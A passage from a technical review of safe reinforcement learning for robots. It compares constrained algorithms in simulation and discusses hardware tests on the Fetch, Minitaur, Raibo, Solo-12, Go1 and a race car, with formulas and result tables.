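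In one experiment, a version of PPO trained with random pole lengths coped better with a changed pole length than ordinary PPO. Another algorithm, RAP, which trained against opponents that disturbed its actions, withstood noise in the actions but was less robust to a wrong pole length. Controllers that used equations of motion were less sensitive to wrong parameters than the learned policies, perhaps because even an inexact model helps. These tests measured how well the controllers balanced the pole and did not count constraint violations. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, a University of Toronto thesis, used the suite to evaluate reinforcement learning algorithms separately on constraint satisfaction, robustness and transfer.

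*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger disturbance on eleven MuJoCo tasks. A second neural network takes the robot's action as input, then pushes the robot's torso to make it fall or break the speed limit. Their algorithm, JointSAC, caps an action's estimated future reward at an estimate of how far from failure the robot will stay, so an action that leads towards failure gets a low value however large its reward.

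The researchers compared JointSAC with a safety filter and three constrained algorithms, all with a cost limit of 0. They ran 1,500 test episodes per task, 300 for each of five trained policies. The table gives return and cost on four of the tasks.

| Task | JointSAC | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, no speed limit | 3,267 / 0.03 | 1,074 / 0.97 | 755 / 0.40 | 1,374 / 0.00 |
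| Hopper velocity (v0) | 1,056 / 0.00 | 1,016 / 1.38 | 1,046 / 17.06 | 937 / 0.90 |
| HalfCheetah velocity (v0) | 1,783 / 0.00 | 2,214 / 152.87 | 2,256 / 0.15 | 453 / 0.01 |
| Ant velocity (v0) | 941 / 0.00 | 113 / 0.89 | 1,252 / 0.12 | −1,510 / 0.04 |

JointSAC's average cost was never above 0.03 on any of the eleven tasks. The three constrained algorithms did worse, but 32 of their 33 results were below the usual cost limit of 25. A cost below that limit can still mean serious failure. On the Hopper task without a speed limit, the cost counts falls, and a fall ends the episode, so PPO-Lagrangian's cost of 0.97 means its robot fell in nearly every episode. The one cost above 25, on HalfCheetah, has a standard deviation of 341, which one failed training run out of five would produce.

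JointSAC's safety on the Ant task is less impressive than the zero makes it look, because the robot can hardly have moved forward. Its return was 941, and staying upright for a full episode already earns 1,000. On the Hopper and HalfCheetah tasks in the table, JointSAC mostly earned good returns.

The choice of forces also favours a good result. The maximum push was 2.5 for the Ant, a little over a quarter of its weight if the unit is newtons, and 30 for the Walker2d task without a speed limit. Rao and colleagues chose challenging forces and report that any larger force led to many violations with every algorithm. They also tuned JointSAC's safety setting for each task so that no violations occurred. All the algorithms had trained against an opponent of this kind, so the tests show that JointSAC can learn to withstand a familiar type of push, but not how it would handle a wrong mass or a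 delayed motor.

### Should the benchmarks include changed physics?

One defense of the standard tasks is that their purpose is to compare learning rules. Ji and colleagues wanted Safety-Gymnasium to make it easier to evaluate and compare safety performance, and Tomilin and colleagues describe CRAX as a research and benchmarking platform. Fixed physics helps with this because no algorithm can win just by training on a floor that is easier to move on. Researchers can test robustness separately afterwards, as Zubia and colleagues did by changing two physical parameters in Safety-Gymnasium.

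*Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) argued that the field needed environments simple enough for wide adoption but realistic enough to represent meaningful robots. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) said safe-control-gym may suit sim-to-real research better than Safety Gym because it offers many ways to imitate the imperfections of real robots.

This defence works only if someone runs the separate test, which the main comparisons left out. Their rankings could change under new physics. PPO-Lagrangian's caution kept it from winning more often on CRAX, but might keep it within the cost limit in an altered simulator. P3O often finished close to that limit and might exceed it there.

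The test would be cheap to add. Running a finished CRAX policy for 128 episodes of 1,000 steps under each of 64 combinations of mass and friction takes

64 × 128 × 1,000 ≈ 8.2 million steps

or 1.6 per cent of the 500 million steps used to train it. For all 1,920 policies in the main comparison, that comes to about 16 billion steps, or between four and five hours at a million steps per second.

### Errors that nobody varied

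A changed-physics test is most informative when a policy fails it. If a small change in friction multiplies the policy's cost in the simulator, the policy is unlikely to be safe on a robot whose friction nobody has measured precisely. Passing is weaker evidence of safety, because the simulator's other assumptions stay the same. Zubia and colleagues changed mass and friction, but all 64 versions of their robot had the same soft contacts, instant motors and exact sensors.

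Varying more properties at once soon becomes impractical, because ten properties with eight values each give more than a billion combinations. A trained opponent like that of Rao and colleagues can search for the worst case without trying every combination, but it finds only failures caused by the forces it is allowed to apply.

Some errors also come from conditions missing from the simulation rather than from a wrong parameter. For example, the Ant might stay safe when researchers scale the friction of the whole floor up and down, but on a real floor, a wet patch could make only its two left feet slip and cause it to veer into a hazard. Researchers could easily simulate such a patch, but only if they thought to include it.

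## Experiments on real robots

Several research groups have run constrained reinforcement learning on physical robots, but few counted constraint violations in those experiments, and even fewer ran competing algorithms on the same robot.

### From MuJoCo to an office corridor

The 2019 paper by Chow and colleagues covers both MuJoCo tasks and a physical robot, so it could have shown directly whether a simulated ranking carries over. Their algorithms use Lyapunov functions, a tool from control theory, to split a limit on total cost into a small limit for every state. One version adds a safety layer to the policy. Suppose the policy proposes action *a*, and the previous policy, which met the limit, would have chosen a_B. The layer checks whether

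g · (a − a_B) ≤ (1 − γ)(d − J_C)

Here *g* measures how fast the expected future cost rises as the action changes, and the right-hand side is one step's share of the unused cost allowance. If the action fails the check, the layer replaces it with the nearest action that passes. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 25 and a current cost of 15, the share is 0.1. If *g* is 2 for a robot with one motor, the new action can exceed the old one by at most 0.05.

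On the HalfCheetah, Circle and Gather tasks in MuJoCo, the Lyapunov algorithms' costs settled below the limit, while a Lagrangian method's hovered around it. The team then trained a simulated wheeled robot with lidar to reach goals under a limit on total collision energy. The Lyapunov algorithms reached the goal within the energy limit more often than the Lagrangian method, but every algorithm's average collision energy was still above the limit at the end of training. The Lyapunov algorithms also outperformed the Lagrangian method in a larger simulated building with more distant goals.

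Only one policy, a version with the safety layer, was tested on the physical robot, a wheeled Fetch. The robot drove 12 routes five times each through an office with narrow corridors and people walking around, covering a total of 500 metres. Chow and colleagues report that it avoided fixed obstacles and people, and sometimes stopped when it could not find a clear path. It also wobbled, which it had not done in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped.

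The ranking from MuJoCo reappeared in a second simulation, but the experiment did not test it on the robot. They did not report a collision count for these drives or run the Lagrangian policy on the Fetch.

### Training on the robot itself

Two teams trained on the robot itself, which removes the gap between simulation and reality. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) uses a task in which mistakes do little harm. A Sawyer arm with seven joints held a 5-centimetre cube and had to move it to random targets. The constraint required the cube to be visible to a camera at least 95 per cent of the time, although obstacles blocked part of the camera's view. The cube could be out of sight for an average of 30 steps in each 600-step episode.

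With a Lagrangian method, the arm learned first to keep the cube visible and then to reach the targets. It learned to follow the edge of an obstacle and turn its wrist so that the cube faced the camera. The published learning curve shows a neural network's estimate of future visibility, not how often the camera lost the cube. Such estimates can be too optimistic, as Gao and colleagues found for predicted cost in simulation. Bohez and colleagues did not show results for a competing method on the arm.

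The same paper includes experiments with the Minitaur, a four-legged robot with eight motors, but only in MuJoCo, not on the physical robot. The simulation was unusually realistic, with sensor noise, a 20-millisecond delay and a detailed motor model. The task was to use as little power as possible while maintaining a minimum speed. For minimum speeds between 0.1 and 0.5 metres per second, the policies' average speed was only 0.01 to 0.05 metres per second above the minimum.

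Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, trained a physical Minitaur from scratch, without any simulated data. They used SAC with a Lagrangian constraint on how far the body tilts:

average of min(15° − |pitch|, 30° − |roll|) ≥ 0

Pitch is forward or backward tilt, and roll is sideways tilt. The robot learned to walk forwards and backwards on flat ground in about an hour and a half, with roughly 60,000 steps for each direction. A single CRAX run has more than 4,000 times as many steps as both directions combined.

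In two of three training runs on flat ground, nobody had to touch the robot. In the third, someone had to free it from a corner twice. An earlier system needed hundreds of such interventions. On a soft mattress and on doormats with crevices, training took about five hours and the robot needed 20 to 30 manual resets.

A run without manual resets can still include many falls, because the Minitaur had a hand-designed routine for getting back up. Much of the improvement also came from a scheduler that was separate from the constraint. Before each episode, it selected the walking direction that would take the robot back towards the centre of the training area.

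Ha and colleagues counted falls in the PyBullet simulator, with five seeds, to isolate the effect of the constraint. The robot fell about 40 times during training with the constraint and more than 100 times without it. A fixed penalty led to even fewer falls, but only with the best of the weights they tried.

Recent work on training falls has also relied on simulation. In *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), a separate recovery controller takes over whenever the robot leaves a region the designer considers safe. Compared with PPO, this reduced training falls by a factor of 255 on the HalfCheetah, 43 on the Ant and 21 on a simulated Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. The method needs a working recovery controller before training starts. Daneshmand and colleagues say they do not claim the method is practical on hardware, since their experiments used far more training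 steps than a physical robot could easily provide.

### Walking robots trained in simulation

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained walking policies in the RaiSim simulator and ran them on two four-legged robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah. They mainly wanted to save engineers from tuning rewards, because earlier walking controllers often used ten or more reward terms that could take months to balance. They kept three reward terms and turned the other requirements into 11 constraints, including limits on joint angles, joint speeds, torques and body contact with the ground.

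Their algorithm adds a logarithmic barrier to the objective for each constraint:

log(d − J_C) / t

The barrier falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit. Its slope is 1 / (t × (d − J_C)). With t = 100, the slope is 0.01 when the cost is one unit below the limit and 1 when the cost is 0.01 below. The barrier therefore discourages the policy from approaching the limit, which P3O's penalty does not do.

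In simulation, Raibo's joint-angle cost was 0.015 with the barrier and 0.025 with P3O, against a limit of 0.025. P3O also reached the limits on several other constraints. This matches its behaviour in CRAX, which used different robots and a different simulator.

Kim and colleagues then recorded about 25 minutes of sensor data while Raibo, trained with the barrier, walked outdoors. They checked the three constraints that its sensors could measure directly:

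| Constraint | Limit | Cost in simulation | Cost on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Joint speed | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Torque | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

All three stayed well within the limit. Costs were lower outdoors than in simulation, but the terrain differed, so this does not show that the simulator overestimates costs. Each cost is an average over the robot's 12 joints, so an angle cost of 0.007 means that 0.7 per cent of joint readings were outside the desired range. If no two joints were out of range at the same time, some joint was out of range 8.4 per cent of the time.

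They did not run P3O on Raibo, so nobody knows whether its smaller margin would have been enough.

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, tested more policies on hardware. Their robot was Solo-12, a light four-legged machine whose motors should not apply more than 3 newton-metres of torque. They trained it in Isaac Gym with a method called Constraints as Terminations, which sets no allowance for total cost. Instead, each violation reduces the value of all later rewards, as if the episode might end at that moment:

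δ = max over constraints of p × min(1, violation / largest recent violation)

The algorithm multiplies the current reward and all later ones by 1 − δ. The setting *p* is 1 for constraints that the robot should never break. For the others, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. With *p* = 0.25, a violation half as large as the largest recent one gives δ = 0.125. Ten such steps in a row reduce later rewards to 0.875¹⁰, or about 26 per cent, of their original value.

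The physical robot had to cross four kinds of obstacle. The researchers tested three versions of the method with four seeds each and ten attempts per obstacle and seed, or 480 attempts in total. One version rewarded the robot for following speed commands, and another made following them a constraint. The third also enforced rules about walking style on every obstacle, while the other two enforced them only on flat ground. The table gives the success rate, then the share of time in which at least one joint exceeded the torque limit.

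| Obstacle | Commands as reward | Commands as constraint | Style rules everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, forwards | 100% / 0.08% | 97.5% / 0.5% | 50% / 2.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% / 0.3% | 85% / 1.8% | 40% / 4.8% |
| Slope | 97.5% / 0.3% | 95% / 1.2% | 30% / 2.0% |
| High platform | 77.5% / 1.1% | 85% / 3.4% | 17.5% / 5.4% |
| Average | 79.4% / 0.5% | 90.6% / 1.7% | 34.4% / 3.7% |

The version with the fewest violations often did not attempt to climb the stairs sideways, like some simulated policies that stayed safe by avoiding the task. The version with style rules everywhere did worst on both measures, so adding constraints made the robot less safe in this case. This may be because a robot that has to keep its body level cannot easily climb a platform.

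Chane-Sane and colleagues compared their method, Constraints as Terminations, with P3O only in simulation, on flat ground. Their version of P3O exceeded the torque limit 8 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for their own method. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, P3O had a torque cost of zero. The two studies used different robots, torque limits and programs, so neither result settles how P3O would behave on a physical robot.

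### What makes transfer work

Researchers can also use MuJoCo to train policies for physical robots. MuJoCo Playground, which Zakka and colleagues released in 2025, is a collection of robot tasks that run on MJX. According to As and colleagues, who used its Go1 task, policies trained in Playground have worked on several kinds of robot without further training. In the Go1 task, the robot walks on flat ground and follows commands to move forwards, move sideways or turn.

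Several features of the set-up help such policies survive the move to hardware. One is that the policy usually doesn't set the torques itself. In the standard Ant task it does, once every 0.05 seconds. On Solo-12, the policy chooses target joint angles 50 times per second, and a simple controller converts them into torques 10,000 times per second:

torque = K_P × (target angle − measured angle) − K_D × joint speed

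With the robot's settings of K_P = 4 and K_D = 0.2, a stationary joint 0.5 radians from its target receives 2 newton-metres of torque. If the leg hits something unexpected, the controller responds about 200 times before the policy next acts. Chane-Sane and colleagues kept these settings low so that the legs would yield and absorb impacts.

Engineers also put effort into matching the simulator to the robot. Bohez and colleagues took the parameters of their simulated Minitaur from data sheets and from measurements of how the real system responds (system identification). Domain randomization is meant to cover the uncertainty that remains after measurement. Kim and colleagues randomized sensor noise, motor friction, controller settings, foot shape, ground friction and delays during training.

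Their policies also had to work without information that only a simulator can provide. They first trained a "teacher" policy that received quantities such as the exact ground friction. They then trained a "student" policy to imitate the teacher from the history of its sensor readings, and ran the student on the robot.

A policy can earn high rewards in simulation with rapid, jerky actions that would wear out a real motor. Kim and colleagues therefore rewarded smooth actions and considered this crucial for preventing motor vibration. For similar reasons, Ha and colleagues filtered out rapid changes in the Minitaur's actions.

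The standard safety benchmarks use fixed physics and exact sensors, and include little of this preparation. That a carefully prepared walking policy works on a Go1 therefore does not show that a policy from the Ant velocity task would stay within its speed limit on a real robot.

### Safe in simulation, unsafe on the robot

As and colleagues tested whether policies that meet a cost limit in simulation also meet it on hardware. They trained every policy entirely in simulation, then ran the policies on a Go1 and a remote-controlled race car.

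The Go1's cost was 1 whenever any joint angle went beyond 75 per cent of its limit in either direction. Excessive joint movement can make the legs collide, which can cause a fall or damage the robot. The car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving a rectangular area. The cost for hitting an obstacle was the car's kinetic energy.

With ordinary domain randomization, policies met the cost limit in simulation on both tasks but clearly exceeded it on both robots. The researchers repeated the Go1 experiment with PPO and a Lagrangian method, the combination that most reliably reduced cost in the main simulated comparisons. This combination also met the limit in simulation but exceeded it on the robot.

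This was hard to see from the Go1's reward, because policies from ordinary randomization lost about as much reward on the real robot as those from SPiDR, the team's method. On the car, ordinary randomization did worse in both respects because the car often overshot its goal.

SPiDR starts from a bound on the real cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL / (1 − γ)) × average error

The error is the distance between the next states that the simulator and reality would produce, averaged over the randomized simulations and the states the policy visits in them. *L* measures how sharply future cost can change between neighbouring states. With γ = 0.99, the error is multiplied by 99*L*, so small errors at each step can add up to a large difference in cost.

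Nobody can measure this error without data from the real robot. SPiDR therefore estimates it from disagreement between simulations:

1. At each step, the program simulates the same action in several copies of the robot with different physical parameters.
2. It calculates the variance of each part of the predicted next state and adds these variances together to get *v*.
3. It trains the policy on the cost c + λv instead of *c*.

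The penalty is close to zero when the robot stands still, because the copies behave alike. If the robot moves violently, small differences in friction or motor strength lead to different outcomes, and the penalty discourages the movement. In simulated tests on three tasks, eight copies were enough to keep the cost within the limit.

SPiDR met the cost limit on both physical robots. The researchers ran five trials on the car and ten on the Go1 for each policy. They also found that two simpler remedies were not enough. Training the car with a stricter cost limit lowered its real cost but did not bring it within the original limit, even when the training limit was zero. In a separate simulated test, ordinary randomization still produced unsafe policies after the researchers widened the range of the car's throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

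The safety proof assumes that the real physics is close to the randomized simulations. If all the simulations share an error, their predictions can be similar but wrong, so the penalty stays low. For example, the training model for the car left out the forces between tyres and ground. SPiDR still worked on the car, perhaps because its more cautious policies drove more slowly, which leaves more room for errors of any kind.

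The choice of λ also complicates the claim that SPiDR is safe from the first run. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large value and lowering it in tests on the robot until the real cost comes close to the limit. If the first value is large enough, those tests are safe, but the engineer has to judge whether it is large enough from knowledge of the simulator.

### The hardware evidence compared

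| Work | Robot | Where it trained | Constraint | Test on hardware | Result on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues | Fetch | Simulation | Total collision energy | 60 drives, 500 metres | No violation count |
| Bohez and colleagues | Sawyer arm | On the robot | Cube visible 95% of the time | Learning run with one obstacle layout | Met, by the network's own estimate |
| Ha and colleagues | Minitaur | On the robot | Body tilt | Three runs on flat ground, others on soft or uneven surfaces | 0, 0 and 2 manual resets on flat ground |
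| Kim and colleagues | Raibo, Mini-cheetah | RaiSim | 11 limits on joints, contacts and gait | 25 minutes of data from Raibo | The three measured limits met |
| Chane-Sane and colleagues | Solo-12 | Isaac Gym | Torque and many others | 480 attempts | Torque too high 0.5 to 3.7% of the time |
| As and colleagues | Race car | Simplified car model | Collision energy and leaving the area | Five trials per policy | Met with SPiDR, broken with ordinary randomization |
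| As and colleagues | Go1 | MuJoCo | Joint angles | Ten trials per policy | Met with SPiDR, broken with ordinary randomization |

These experiments bear on three separate claims about transfer.

#### A simulator can train policies that run on robots

This claim has the strongest support. With SPiDR, the Go1 completed all its trials without falling after training only in MuJoCo. Policies trained in RaiSim and Isaac Gym crossed rough terrain and climbed stairs, so other simulators can also produce policies that work on real robots, and success depends on the preparation as well as the physics engine. However, the claim covers only the ability to perform a task. The Go1 policies trained with ordinary randomization walked well while breaking the safety limit.

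#### Constrained methods can keep robots within limits

The evidence from real robots is positive but narrow. Raibo met three limits for 25 minutes, and SPiDR met its limits on two robots. Earlier work on constrained walking, including that of Kim and colleagues, mainly used constraints to shape the gait and checked them in simulation, according to As and colleagues. That description overlooks the outdoor measurements on Raibo, but most of the 11 constraints were indeed never measured on the robot.

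Researchers mostly measured limits that protect the robot from damaging itself, partly because joint sensors are accurate. Evidence about protecting people is much weaker. The race car avoided obstacles at fixed, known positions while a motion-capture system tracked the car. The Fetch was the only robot in these experiments that drove among people going about their day, but nobody counted its collisions.

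The experiments also include too few trials to rule out occasional failures. If five Go1 policies complete ten trials each without a fall, the true fall rate could still be almost 6 per cent, since 0.942⁵⁰ is about 0.05.

#### Benchmark rankings predict rankings on robots

This claim is almost untested. None of these teams compared CPO, FOCOPS, P3O and PPO-Lagrangian on a robot, or reproduced a standard Safety Gym or Safety-Gymnasium task on hardware. The warning from Ji and colleagues that Safety-Gymnasium results may not transfer therefore still applies.

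The closest evidence comes from As and colleagues, who compared SPiDR with an older robust method called RAMU. The two performed about equally well on four simulated tasks with changed physical parameters, but on the Go1, RAMU followed its commands in only 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest.

The comparison was not entirely fair to RAMU, which trained in a single version of the simulator, without domain randomization. As and colleagues think this is the main reason it failed, and they suggest adding domain randomization to RAMU. The simulated tasks also used different robots. Still, one simulated test agreed with the hardware result. SPiDR clearly outperformed RAMU when the researchers trained a simulated car with simple equations and tested it with more realistic ones that included tyre forces. Tests that change the model's structure may therefore predict hardware results better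 than tests that change its parameters, although comparing one pair of algorithms is not enough to establish this.

A proper test of whether the simulator's ranking of algorithms holds on a real robot would not need an unusual amount of hardware time. Five algorithms with five seeds each and ten trials per policy make 250 trials, about half as many as Chane-Sane and colleagues ran on Solo-12. All five algorithms would need the same robot, randomization and tuning effort, and a cost limit that an unconstrained policy exceeds. If the two rankings were unrelated, they would match exactly only 1 time in 120.
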